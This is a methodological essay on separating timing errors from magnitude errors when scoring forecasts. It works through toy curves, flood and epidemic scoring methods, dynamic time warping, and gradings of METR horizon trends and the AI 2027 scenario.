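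Identifying the kind of error takes more than one threshold, because L and S both reach 50 exactly one step late. Thresholds at 30, 50 and 70 distinguish them. L is one step late at all three, while S is a third of a step late at 30, one step late at 50, and has not reached 70 when the window closes.

The slope also determines how precise a threshold date is. A two-point error in the score moves the date by a tenth of a step where the curve gains 20 points per step, but by two steps where it gains one point per step.

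Turning points, the dates on which the rate of progress changes, can separate L from S better than levels can. F gains 10, 20, 20 and 10 points in its four steps, so it rises fastest between dates 2 and 4. S gains 6, 12, 12 and 6, so it rises fastest on the predicted dates, but at 60% of the predicted rate. L gains 0, 10, 20 and 20, so it reaches the full predicted rate one step late. Rates are much noisier than levels because a scorer computes them from differences between scores. With few model releases, the fastest stretch may only reflect when a company chose to publish. A steady exponential also has no turning point on a logarithmic scale.

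On a plateau, the slope is zero and the timing error is not well defined. L reaches a score of 20 on date 1, as forecast, but stays there until date 2. It is on time if we measure when it reaches 20, and a step late if we measure when it leaves. The problem is worse near a benchmark's ceiling. If flawed tests capped SWE-bench Verified at 84%, AI 2027's prediction of 85% would be one point too high, but scores would never reach it, so its lag would have no limit. Hydrologists face the same problem when a river is low and its level barely changes. Seibert and colleagues consider time offsets difficult or impossible to detect in those periods, so they measure only the vertical error. That rule is also sensible for flat stretches of a capability curve.

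### How epidemic forecasters score a peak

The week when a flu season peaks and the height of that peak are separate facts. Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017), in *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts*, compared six versions of one influenza model on the 2013–14 season in the United States. They ranked the versions from 1 (best) to 6 (worst) on eight features, including the height of the peak, its week, the start of the season and the moment when cases take off. For each feature, they averaged each version's ranks over six error measures.

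In the first of ten regions, version 4 was best on the height of the peak, with an average rank of 1.17, but its average rank on the date of the peak was 3.33. Version 5 was best on the date, also with 1.17, but averaged 4.17 on the height. Version 1 was worst on the height but best on the date of take-off. These results cover one season and one model, so the exact ranks mean little. Still, anyone who chose a version by a single overall score would not have known whether it was weaker on height or on timing.

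Their definitions can easily mix the two errors again. Take-off is the first time the average rise over two weeks exceeds 150 cases a week, so a smaller epidemic with the right timing may pass that threshold late or never. The five-point example has the same problem. With a threshold of 15 points a step, F takes off on date 2, L on date 3 and S never, although S grows fastest exactly when predicted. "Speed" is the rise from the start of the season to the peak, divided by the time it takes, so a peak twice as high that takes twice as long to arrive gets the same value.

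Their rule for the start of the season is better suited to borrowing. Influenza's share of medical visits has to exceed a baseline, which is the average share in quiet weeks of the previous three seasons plus two standard deviations. They model this baseline on the one used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Because it is calculated from earlier data, nobody can adjust it to suit the outcome.

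In *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported signed errors for the date and height of the peak alongside the root mean square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error). When a season had several waves, they scored the largest. On US data for flu-like illness, the KAN-ODEs model had the second-lowest RMSE in their main comparison but missed the date of the true peak by 28 weeks. Four other models missed by the same amount. This suggests that these models predicted no real peak and that their highest values fell at one edge of the window. If so, the 28 weeks is not a useful measure of delay. A scorer should check that a forecast predicts the event at all before measuring its timing error.

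### The double penalty

The double penalty for a misplaced peak depends on the curve coming back down, as a small invented example shows.

| Observed | Forecast | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Peak: 10, 10, 50, 10, 10 | Peak one step late: 10, 10, 10, 50, 10 | 80 |
| Peak: 10, 10, 50, 10, 10 | Flat: 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 |
| Lasting rise: 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 | Rise one step late: 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 | 40 |
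| Lasting rise: 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 | Flat: 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 120 |

The forecast that puts the peak one date late is wrong by 40 points on both date 3 and date 4, while the flat forecast is wrong by 40 points only on date 3. If the rise lasts, the late forecast is wrong only on date 3, because both curves stay up from date 4. The flat forecast is wrong from date 3 onwards.

For a rising step, the total error also keeps growing with the delay, by 40 points for each further time step until the window closes, but for a peak it stops growing once the forecast and observed peaks no longer overlap. Ehret and Zehe (2011), in *Series distance*, shifted an artificial 17-hour flood earlier and later in time and computed the RMSE for each shift. The error rose steeply at first and hardly changed beyond about ten hours. From 18 hours, the shifted flood no longer overlapped the original and the error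 was constant, so a forecast of this flood that was a day out would have the same RMSE as one that was a week out.

In their experiment, shifting the flood by three hours gave an RMSE of 13 cubic metres a second, and making it 1.5 times too large with the right timing gave 12. The two errors score roughly the same because of the formula and the shape of the flood, not because anyone chose to treat them as equal. Ehret and Zehe think RMSE puts too much weight on timing when floods are short and steep. When the timing was already wrong, an overestimate of 50% also scored much worse than an underestimate of 50%. A forecaster who is unsure of the timing can therefore improve the score by predicting a smaller flood than they expect.

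Rising curves avoid the double penalty, but a flat forecast can still score better unfairly. Srivastava, Singh and Lee (2022), in *Shape-based Evaluation of Epidemic Forecasts*, describe one model that always predicts a surge but overstates it, and another that always predicts no change. If cases rise from 10 to 20, a forecast of 40 misses by 20, while a forecast of 10 misses by only 10. They prefer to score shape, by correlating both the forecast and the outcome with a few standard shapes, such as a surge or a steady decrease. Correlation ignores scale, so the overstated surge still counts as a surge.

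Correlation would be the wrong tool for separating L from S. S is a scaled-down copy of F, so its correlation with F is exactly 1, while L's correlation with F is 0.95. A score based on correlation would ignore the missing 40% of the gain in S and mark L down for its delay.

The double penalty can also return if the scorer grades the progress made in each period, such as a benchmark's quarterly improvement, instead of the level reached. In the table's lasting rise, the observed gains are 0, 40, 0 and 0, and the late forecast's gains are 0, 0, 40 and 0. Each series of gains forms a peak, and the peaks fall in different periods, so the error is 80 again.

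### Matching events before measuring them

Hydrologists have gone furthest in automating the comparison an expert makes by eye between two flood curves, but most still compare observed and modelled flow at the same time points. Lerat and Anderssen, in *Model calibration with timing offset*, write this classical approach as f(t) = g(t) + ε(t), where f is the observed flow and g the modelled flow, so ε includes any timing error. Towler and McCreight (2021) report in *A wavelet-based approach to streamflow event identification and modeled timing error evaluation* that explicit evaluation of timing is still rare.

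Ehret and Zehe's Series Distance first matches parts of the observed and predicted curves. It treats each period above a chosen flow as an event, and pairs an observed event with a predicted one if they overlap or nearly do. It divides each event into rising and falling segments, ignoring minor fluctuations until both events have the same number of segments. Finally, it compares points that are equally far through matching segments, such as the halfway points of the observed and predicted rises. The horizontal distance between two such points is the timing error, and the vertical distance is the amplitude error.

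Forecast and observed events that have no match have no timing or magnitude error. They count as false alarms or misses in a separate score, hits / (hits + misses + false alarms). A forecast of a flood that never came is a false alarm, however large the predicted flood was. This distinction is useful for capability forecasts because a milestone that nobody has reached is different from one that was reached late.

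The result depends on choices made in the matching. A fixed flow threshold often produced odd misses and false alarms when floods peaked just above or below it, so Seibert and colleagues let users supply their own list of events or treat the whole record as one event. They also automated the decision about which small fluctuations to ignore, by minimising a weighted sum of the timing error, the amplitude error and two penalties for simplifying too much. With all the weight on timing, the method compares values on the same date and the miss appears as an error of size, provided that the nodes of the two curves (the points joined by straight lines) have the same positions. With all the weight on amplitude, the matched points move apart in time, and more of the miss appears as an error of timing. The researchers warn against such extremes, but choosing intermediate weights still means judging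 which error to prefer. In *Interactive comment on “Disentangling timing and amplitude errors in streamflow simulations”* (2016), an anonymous referee asked on what basis anyone could show that the new version was better than the old one. This is hard to show because flood records don't include a true division between the two errors to check against.

The matching rule handles S correctly in the five-point example. Both F and S rise from date 1 to date 5, so matching points fall on the same dates, the lag is zero and the whole average error of 12 points counts as amplitude. The rule does worse on L, whose rise starts on date 2. Because the window closes on date 5, the rule matches three steps of L with four steps of F. This gives an average lag of half a step and an average amplitude error of 7.5 points, although L is purely late. If the window ran to date 6, with F staying at 80 and L also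 reaching 80, the rule would give a lag of one step and no amplitude error. The error arises because the rule treats an unfinished rise as finished, and scores on most AI benchmarks are still rising when a forecast comes due.

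## Fitting a delay, a pace and a ceiling

A scorer can avoid having to decide where a rise ends by fitting an adjusted copy of the whole forecast to the record:

O(t) ≈ a + g·F(p·t − d),

with t counted from the start of the forecast. The delay d and the pace p act on the time axis, while the gain g and the level a act on the score. Setting d = 0, p = 1, g = 1 and a = 0 gives back the original forecast. A gain below 1 would also shrink the starting score, so a scorer who wants to keep the start in place sets a = (1 − g)·F(0). The formula then becomes the smaller-gain rule that generated S in the five-point example.

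If the forecast levels off, d and p change when the copy reaches its ceiling, and g and a change how high the ceiling is. Sometimes the scorer knows the ceiling from other evidence. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. Suppose flawed tests cap the benchmark at 84% and the forecasters had assumed a cap of 100%. The room above 72% shrinks from 28 points to 12, so the gain is 12/28, or 0.43. Applying it lowers the forecast from 85% to 77.6% and the miss from 10.5 points to about 3. This adjustment is generous because it assumes that the flawed problems slowed every step of progress in proportion, and the best system was still well below the cap.

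### One free parameter at a time

Least squares chooses the parameter values that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The best gain g is Σxy/Σx², where x is the predicted gain since the start and y is the observed gain. For S this is 4260/7100 = 0.6. The delay and the pace are inside F, so the scorer has to try many values and keep the best. It helps to try the whole plausible range. When the delay is the only free parameter for S, the error has one low point at 0.92 steps and a lower one at 1.22, and a search that starts near zero would stop at 0.92.

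Fitting all four parameters at once asks too much of a short record. Five scores leave almost nothing to test the fit with, and on a straight stretch the parameters cannot be separated anyway. If F(t) = α + βt, the copy is

(a + gα − gβd) + gβp·t,

which has one intercept and one slope. The data can fix those two numbers, but many combinations of the four parameters produce them. A more informative method is to free one parameter at a time, hold the others at their neutral values, and compare the errors. The table does this for the five-point example, assuming that F was flat at 20 before the first date. The errors are RMSE in points.

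| Free parameter | Best value, L | Error, L | Best value, S | Error, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.1 | – | 15.1 |
| Delay | 1 step | 0 | 1.22 steps | 7.1 |
| Pace | 0.68 | 5.1 | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Gain, start kept | 0.68 | 7.1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Level | −12 points | 7.5 | −12 points | 9.1 |

The best-fitting paces for L and S are almost the same, although a slower pace caused neither outcome. Someone who reported only a pace would say that progress went about two-thirds as fast as predicted in both cases. The fitting errors are more useful here than the fitted values. They favour a delay quite clearly for L, but if the scores are uncertain by a few points, they rule out neither a smaller gain nor a slower pace for S.

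The pace can also be calculated separately for each date by dividing the time the forecast took to reach the observed score by the time that had actually passed.

| Steps since the start | Implied pace, L | Implied pace, S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The implied pace stays between about 0.6 and 0.7 for S but climbs from 0 to 0.75 for L, as it must when the delay is fixed. If progress runs d behind the forecast, the implied pace after time t is (t − d)/t = 1 − d/t, which rises towards 1 as the delay becomes a smaller share of the time elapsed. A pace that keeps rising from one grading to the next may therefore mean only that progress started late.

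Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) give a reason in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* to keep every fit close to the best one. They trained 19 neural forecasting architectures on 11 datasets and found that models with almost the same error often predicted quite different trajectories, sometimes changing in opposite directions. They also prove that limiting the average squared error only weakly limits any single prediction. The largest possible disagreement on one date grows with the square root of the number of steps forecast, because all the allowed error could fall on that date.

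With a tolerance of 4 points of RMSE on the five-point example, their approach keeps delays of 0.72 to 1.30 steps for L and rejects every pace and gain. For S, it keeps gains of 0.49 to 0.71 and paces of 0.56 to 0.69. If F stays at 80 after date 5, S stays at 56 under a gain of 0.6, but under a pace of 0.62 it reaches 71 one step later and eventually 80.

Predicting scores left out of the fit is a harder test than matching scores used in it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares candidate curves by how well they predict held-out data. For S, a pace of 0.68 comes within one point of every score on the first four dates, but it predicts 64 for date 5, when the score is 56. A gain of 0.6 predicts 56 exactly. For L, the pace that best fits the first four dates is 0.60, which predicts 58 for date 5, when the score is 70.

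### Why the lag of best correlation fails on steady trends

A common way to estimate a lag is to slide the forecast along the time axis and keep the shift at which it correlates best with the record. This works on L, where a shift of one step raises the correlation from 0.95 to 1.

Every shift of a straight line gives the same correlation. If a line rises 10 points per step, delaying it by one step lowers every value by 10, which does not change the correlation. Delaying an exponential multiplies every value by a constant, which does not change the correlation either. The most useful capability trends are close to one or the other, so the method cannot find a lag on them even when the data have no noise.

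Software will usually return a lag anyway. Shifting the forecast in time leaves some dates without a predicted value, and most programs drop those dates. The best-fitting shift then depends on which noisy scores remain. When only two dates overlap, any two rising curves have a correlation of exactly 1.

Correlating the gains in each period instead of the levels helps if the curve has a bend. For L, the correlation of the gains is 0.30 without a shift and 1 with a shift of one step, a much clearer difference than between 0.95 and 1 for the levels. But a steady trend has equal gains in every period, so only the noise is left to correlate. Least squares does give a lag on a straight line because it compares levels, but it assumes that the forecast was right about the level, which is often in doubt.

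### A METR forecast scored three ways

The following case is simple arithmetic on METR's published horizons, not a result of METR's own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and has a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes in METR's table of January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later and has 320 minutes. Suppose a forecaster had started from the first model and extended METR's long-run trend, a doubling every 207 days. The forecast for the second model's release date is

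60 × 2^(273/207) ≈ 150 minutes.

The observed horizon of 320 minutes was 2.1 times as long as predicted. Growing from 60 to 320 minutes takes log₂(320/60) = 2.42 doublings, or 500 days at the predicted rate. It took 273 days, so progress was 227 days early, which implies a pace 500/273 = 1.8 times the predicted one.

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Progress was 38 days early with a pace of 1.1 at the low end, and 473 days early with a pace of 2.7 at the high end. This range is too narrow because it was calculated as if the 60 minutes were exact. METR later lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, a correction that would bring the central estimate of the pace down to no lower than 1.6.

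The forecast also mixes two versions of METR's task suite. The 207-day trend comes from the older version, but both horizons come from the newer one. Costa found about 1.2 doublings on the newer version for each doubling on the older. Converting the trend to the newer version gives a doubling about every 172 days and a pace of 1.5. If that conversion holds, a good part of the apparent speed-up may come from the change of task suite.

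The choice of trend matters even more. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) cites two of METR's doubling times, 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, and notes that the second rests on few data points. The forecasters' own estimate was 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9. Applied to the same two models, these trends give opposite verdicts:

| Predicted doubling time | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 | Timing of progress | Pace |
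|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 150 minutes | 227 days early | 1.8 |
| 4.5 months | 239 minutes | 58 days early | 1.2 |
| 3.5 months | 355 minutes | 16 days late | 0.9 |

Two models cannot show whether progress kept gaining on the forecast or jumped ahead once. The two record-setting models that METR measured between them help a little:

| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Horizon in minutes | Days ahead of the 207-day trend | Implied pace |
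|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 121 | 158 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 214 | 216 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 320 | 227 | 1.8 |

The implied pace falls steadily as L rises. Most of the lead had appeared by the time o3 came out, less than two months into the forecast. A constant lead of 200 days, fitted to these three models, has a typical error of 30 days, compared with 74 days for a constant pace of 2.0. The pace up to Claude Opus 4.5 is only 1.3 when measured from o3 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

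A starting value that was too low could produce the same pattern. If the true horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 100 minutes, every lead in the table would shrink by 153 days, and the paces would be 1.1, 1.4 and 1.3. The confidence intervals are too wide to distinguish a jump from a low first measurement. Either is a better description than "1.8 times as fast". Extending that pace into 2026 would mean extrapolating from a single gap at the start.

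### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027, in the largest public attempt to score a scenario by its pace. It gave each quantitative prediction a multiplier, its term for the pace. The grading used data up to the end of 2025, so it excluded Claude Opus 4.6. The calculations are in a linked spreadsheet, but the published figures show how much the components differ.

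| Prediction | Outcome | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 on a straight line between the two predicted scores |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Close to the central trajectory of the April 2025 model | 1.04, or 0.66 against the graph with an error |
| OpenAI's valuation at $500 billion in June 2025, from $300 billion in April | Reached by October 2025 | 0.44 |
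| OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.16, implied by an average of 0.80 with valuation |
| Speed-up of AI software research from using AI ("uplift") | Far below the predicted path | 0.17 |

The valuation multiplier directly compares times. In the scenario, the valuation rises from $300 billion to $500 billion in two to three months. OpenAI took about six, so the multiplier must be between a third and a half. For SWE-bench Verified, the multiplier of 0.19 is a gain of 2.5 points divided by the predicted 13. If progress follows a straight line, the share of the predicted gain achieved equals the pace, so this item cannot show whether progress was slow or small.

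The 0.17 for uplift reflects an error in the fitted model's level, a, rather than a slow pace or a small gain. The newsletter Second Thoughts cited it as a sign that AI was contributing far less to research than predicted. Two of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, explained that the figure was low because they had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, when the scenario began. Kokotajlo describes the slope as similar to what they expected, with the whole line shifted down.

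A wrong starting level can look like a slow pace. Suppose a forecast says AI will speed up research by 20% at the start of a period and 40% at the end, but the true figures are 5% and 25%. The gain is 20 points in both cases, but 25% is only a quarter of the way from 20% to 40%, so the multiplier is 0.25. AI 2027 places the automation of coding at the start of 2027. If the 0.17 multiplier for uplift is treated as a pace, that milestone moves to the middle of 2035. If the forecast line is only shifted in time, uplift was about seven and a half months behind at the end of 2025, and the milestone arrives in the late summer of 2027. Lifland also points out that uplift is an educated guess, because nobody can observe it directly.

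The forecasters' headline result was that progress went at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged within categories of prediction and then across them, which gave 58 to 66% depending on the method. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The forecasters prefer the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on pace. (The largest training run may be an exception, since they doubt that any company had substantially exceeded GPT-4.5.) Giving compute less weight makes sense, because their main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of compute produces. But the choice of averaging method changes the result by 10 to 20 percentage points, which is more than the whole range they display.

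Averaging multipliers also makes the forecast look better than averaging times would. If one indicator moves at 0.5 times the predicted pace and another at 1, the average multiplier is 0.75. But the progress predicted for one year takes two years on the first indicator and one on the second. The average is 1.5 years, which corresponds to a multiplier of 0.67. Very low multipliers widen this gap, and the grading had at least two below 0.2. Since the grading was meant to predict dates, there is a case for averaging times instead.

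AI 2027, a scenario that starts in April 2025, has AI go from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. To project when this takeoff would happen at a different pace, the AI Futures Project divides the time from the scenario's start by that pace. At a pace of 0.65, the 1.75 years to the beginning of 2027 become 2.7 and the 2.75 years to its end become 4.2, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters also expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers. After adjusting for this with their own model, they projected a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

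In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at roughly 70 to 90%. The Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Some of the improvement is real. By the time of the exchange at Second Thoughts, revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and valuations were about on trend. But the forecasters had also removed old predictions, including the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which contained the very low result on SWE-bench Verified. They also began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models. The two gradings therefore cover different sets of predictions, so the increase in the estimated pace is weak evidence that progress sped up.

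### Whether a past pace continues

The two gradings look more stable as delays than as paces. A pace of 0.65 after nine months puts progress 3.2 months behind. A pace of 0.75 after sixteen months puts it 4 months behind, with a range of 1.6 to 4.8 months for paces of 0.9 to 0.7. If the pace had stayed at 0.65, the delay would have grown to 5.6 months. If the delay had stayed at 3.2 months, the pace at sixteen months would have been 0.80, well inside the range that the forecasters reported. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written six months after the scenario came out, reports that one score passed the level projected for August on 3 October, about a month late, which is a pace of roughly 0.83.

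If the delay is fixed at four months, the Automated Coder arrives around the end of April 2027. If the pace is instead a constant 0.75, it arrives in August.

The valuation multiplier shows why these paces may not be stable. If it had stayed at 0.44, OpenAI's valuation should have kept falling further behind the scenario, but only a few months after the grading, Lifland judged valuations to be about on trend.

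There is also direct evidence that the rate of progress changes. Epoch AI found strong signs of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, including its own index and the logarithm of METR's horizon, apparently because of reasoning models. Globaia (2026), a dashboard with data up to April 2026, shows the horizon on METR's newer suite doubling every 129 days since 2023. A forecast with a constant 207-day doubling would need a pace of 1.6 for that period, and no single pace would suit the full record since 2019. Acceleration is less of a problem for a scenario such as AI 2027, which predicts it. Such a scenario can be tested on whether the record speeds up as much as predicted, but most of the predicted speed-up was still to come when the forecasters graded it.

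People who follow the inputs to AI progress disagree about whether it will speed up or slow down next. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* replaced an earlier expectation that progress would be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025 with one that it would be a decent amount faster, because of a coming increase in training compute and better software around the models. The AI Futures Project's adjustment for slower growth in compute and staff implies slower progress, although over a longer period.

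The forecasters give the pace method little weight. Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the Automated Coder only one month earlier because of it. He is encouraged that the method roughly agrees with his others, which extrapolate time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, but the agreement is looser than it sounds. His simple uplift estimate starts from a speed-up of 2 and doubles the part above 1 every five months. It reaches its endpoint of 20 after 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. That fits the early 2028 he gets from a pace of 60%, but 60% is below the range of his own grading.

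Another grading of AI 2027 may not show whether progress is behind the forecast by a fixed delay or moving at a constant slower pace. At the end of 2026, 21 months after publication, a fixed delay of four months would give a measured pace of 0.81, while a constant slower pace would give 0.75. This 6-point difference is much smaller than the 20-point range produced in August by varying the metrics and the averaging method.

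## Dynamic time warping and related matching distances

A single fitted delay or pace cannot describe progress that runs late for a year and then catches up. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets the delay vary from point to point. Engineers developed it for speech recognition, because people say the same word at different speeds. Samara, Laperre and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamic Time Warping as a Means to Assess Solar Wind*, applied it to solar wind forecasts, where most modeled fast streams arrive earlier or later than the observed ones.

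DTW pairs points of the forecast with points of the record that have similar values, even on different dates, and adds up the differences within the pairs. The pairing must match the first point of the forecast with the first point of the record and the last with the last, keep both series in date order, and include every point. A point can belong to several pairs.

### How the algorithm finds the cheapest match

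The possible matchings can be laid out in a table with the forecast down the side and the record across the top. The cell in row i and column j pairs the forecast's i-th value with the record's j-th value and contains their absolute difference, |F_i − O_j|. A complete matching is a path from the top left cell to the bottom right one that moves one cell right, down or diagonally at each step. The path straight down the diagonal pairs each date with itself, so its cells add up to the ordinary sum of absolute errors, which is 60 for both L and S.

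A table for five dates already contains 321 paths, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the series. DTW doesn't need to try them all, because the cheapest route to a cell has to pass through one of three neighbours. The lowest total cost of reaching a cell is therefore

D(i, j) = |F_i − O_j| + min{D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1)},

starting from D(1, 1) = |F_1 − O_1|. Filling in the table row by row for F and L gives these totals:

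| | L = 20 | L = 20 | L = 30 | L = 50 | L = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 20 | **0** | **0** | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| F = 30 | 10 | 10 | **0** | 20 | 60 |
| F = 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 | **0** | 20 |
| F = 70 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 20 | **0** |
| F = 80 | 150 | 150 | 110 | 50 | **10** |

The bottom right cell holds the DTW cost, 10. To recover the path, shown in bold, the algorithm starts there and repeatedly steps back to the neighbour with the lowest total. The path pairs F's opening 20 with both of L's 20s, then pairs F's 30, 50 and 70 with the same scores in L one date later. These pairs add nothing to the total. The whole 10 comes from the final pair, because DTW must match the last points of the two series, and by the end of the window F has reached 80 and L only 70.

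DTW has found the delay without anyone specifying it, but the low cost does not mean the forecast was on time, because the cost measures only the mismatch left after warping. Samara and colleagues, for example, shift a short series by one place, keep its first and last values, and get a cost of zero. The cost also grows with the number of pairs, so *Physics-based model of solar wind stream interaction regions* (2023) divides it by that number. For L, this gives 10/6, or 1.7 points per pair, compared with the ordinary mean error of 12.

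### The temporal distortion index

The path itself contains the timing error. If the h-th forecast value is paired with the j-th observed value, that pair is h − j steps off the diagonal. The temporal distortion index adds up the squares of these departures and divides by the squared length k of the series:

TDI = (1/k²) · Σ (h − j)², summed over all pairs on the path.

For L, four of the six pairs are one step off, so the index is 4/25 = 0.16.

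The name comes from wind power research. *Introducing the Temporal Distortion Index to perform a bidimensional analysis* (Frías-Paredes, Mallor and colleagues, 2015) proposed the index as a complement to the usual error scores. According to *Benchmarking of Deep Learning Irradiance Forecasting Models from Sky Images* (Paletta, Arbod and Lasenby, 2021), the original index is the area between the path and the diagonal, as a share of the whole area below the diagonal. The squared form came later, in *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models* (Le Guen and Thome, 2019). Le Guen and Thome call it their own generalisation in *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria* (2021). *Addressing Prediction Delays in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) also scores the path with a table of penalties instead of an area.

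For L, the area formula gives 44% and the squared formula gives 0.16, so readers need to know which formula a paper uses before comparing numbers. Squaring also makes one pair two steps off count as much as four pairs each one step off.

Neither formula shows whether the forecast was early or late. Paletta and colleagues therefore also report a "temporal distortion mix", which compares the areas on the two sides of the diagonal and runs from −1 (the forecast is entirely ahead of the record) to 1 (entirely behind). They used it on four neural networks that predict sunlight from photographs of the sky. The best predictions ten minutes ahead had an error 20.4% lower than that of a baseline that assumes cloud conditions stay the same. The mix, unlike the error score, showed that the predictions lagged behind the real changes, so the networks were mostly reacting to clouds rather than anticipating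 them.

### How a small gain becomes a delay

Sunlight rises and falls many times in a few hours, which gives DTW plenty of features to line up. A frontier curve offers far fewer. The path for F and S shows what happens:

| Forecast F | Outcome S | Difference | Steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (date 1) | 20 (date 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 30 (date 2) | 26 (date 2) | 4 | 0 |
| 30 (date 2) | 38 (date 3) | 8 | 1 |
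| 50 (date 3) | 50 (date 4) | 0 | 1 |
| 70 (date 4) | 56 (date 5) | 14 | 1 |
| 80 (date 5) | 56 (date 5) | 24 | 0 |

The cost is 50 and the distortion is 3/25 = 0.12, not much below the 0.16 for L. But S has no delay, because it was built by shrinking F's gains on the predicted dates. The distortion mix is −1 for both L and S, which would mean S is purely late. DTW compares only values, so on a rising curve it can't distinguish a value that is too low from one that belongs to an earlier date, and it treats low scores as late ones.

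Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) make the same objection in general terms in *TILDE-Q*. They argue that DTW can align two series properly only if both cover the same range, and that noise can spoil the alignment even then. Any index computed from a misaligned path will also be wrong. They were promoting a rival method, but the five-point example supports their objection.

The two costs, 10 and 50, do separate the outcomes. Warping removes five-sixths of the error in L and only a sixth of the error in S. It helps to look at every intermediate amount of warping as well, an idea from Frías-Paredes, Mallor-Giménez and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing energy forecasting inaccuracy by simultaneously considering temporal and absolute errors*. They plot the two errors against each other as a Pareto frontier, the set of matches in which neither error can fall unless the other rises. For the five-point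 example, the lowest absolute error at each permitted level of distortion is:

| Distortion allowed | Error left, L | Error left, S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.08 | 40 | 54 |
| 0.12 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.16 | 10 | 50 |

For L the error falls steeply as the permitted distortion rises, while for S it barely changes. Reporting only the end of each frontier would hide this difference. *Dynamic mean absolute error as new measure for assessing forecasting errors* (Frías-Paredes, Mallor-Giménez and colleagues, 2018) combines the temporal and absolute errors in one index. This makes forecasts easier to rank, but two different kinds of error can again receive the same score.

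### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers have proposed many ways to restrain DTW, mostly because of what Samara and colleagues call singularities, where DTW matches one point to a long run of points in the other series. Frontier curves are prone to singularities because if the best score stays the same for six months, DTW can match all six monthly values to a single forecast value without increasing the total distance. The following table shows how the main remedies affect L and S.

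| Version of DTW | Cost, L | Distortion, L | Cost, S | Distortion, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 0.16 | 50 | 0.12 |
| Band narrower than one step | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Penalty of 5 points per step (left out of the cost shown) | 10 | 0.16 | 60 | 0 |
| Open end | 0 | 0.16 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Both series rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching gains instead of scores | 20 | 0.13 to 0.44 | 24 | 0 |

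**Bands.** A band limits matching to pairs of dates within a set number of steps of each other. A common width is 10% of the series, which on five dates is half a step and so allows no warping. A band of one step changes nothing here, because neither path pairs dates more than one step apart. On a longer record, setting a band means treating no delay as longer than its width, so any excess counts as an error of magnitude.

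**Penalties.** Weighted versions of DTW add a penalty that grows with the path's distance from the diagonal. At 5 points per step, the alignment correctly shows L as late and S as on time. At 2 points S still appears late, and at 15 even L appears on time. The penalty sets how many points of score a step of delay is worth, so the scorer has to decide in advance how to weigh timing error against magnitude error. Samara and colleagues describe a variant that multiplies the running total by a factor whenever the path moves sideways or down. Any factor above about 1.3 corrects S and leaves L unchanged, but only because L's running total is close to zero when those moves occur.

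They also list rules that limit the shape of the path, such as requiring a diagonal step with every step sideways or down. One such rule lets the path jump over points, which reduces the distance between S and F from 50 to 28. The match has not improved, because the reduction comes from skipping S's 38 and F's 70.

**Open ends.** The cost of L comes entirely from the last pair, so L matches perfectly if the record is allowed to end partway through the forecast. But this makes S look later than L, because DTW now pairs S's final 56 with the forecast's 50 from two dates earlier, which lowers the cost to 18 and doubles the distortion to 0.24. Samara and colleagues keep the ends fixed and choose a window in which each fast stream is complete and has quiet periods on both sides. A scorer of AI forecasts can rarely do this, because the rise is usually still under way.

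The METR case from the previous section has the same problem in the opposite direction. The 207-day trend predicted horizons of 60, 71, 104 and 150 minutes on the release dates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The observed horizons were 60, 121, 214 and 320 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, DTW reduces the total error from 2.9 doublings to 2.1. More than three-quarters of the remaining error comes from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which DTW has to match to the forecast's final value of 150 minutes. Extending the trend line past the window would allow closer matches. The release dates are also unevenly spaced. The first two gaps are 51 and 113 days, so a path that is "one step" off could mean a timing error of either length. Sampling both curves at regular intervals before applying DTW would remove this ambiguity.

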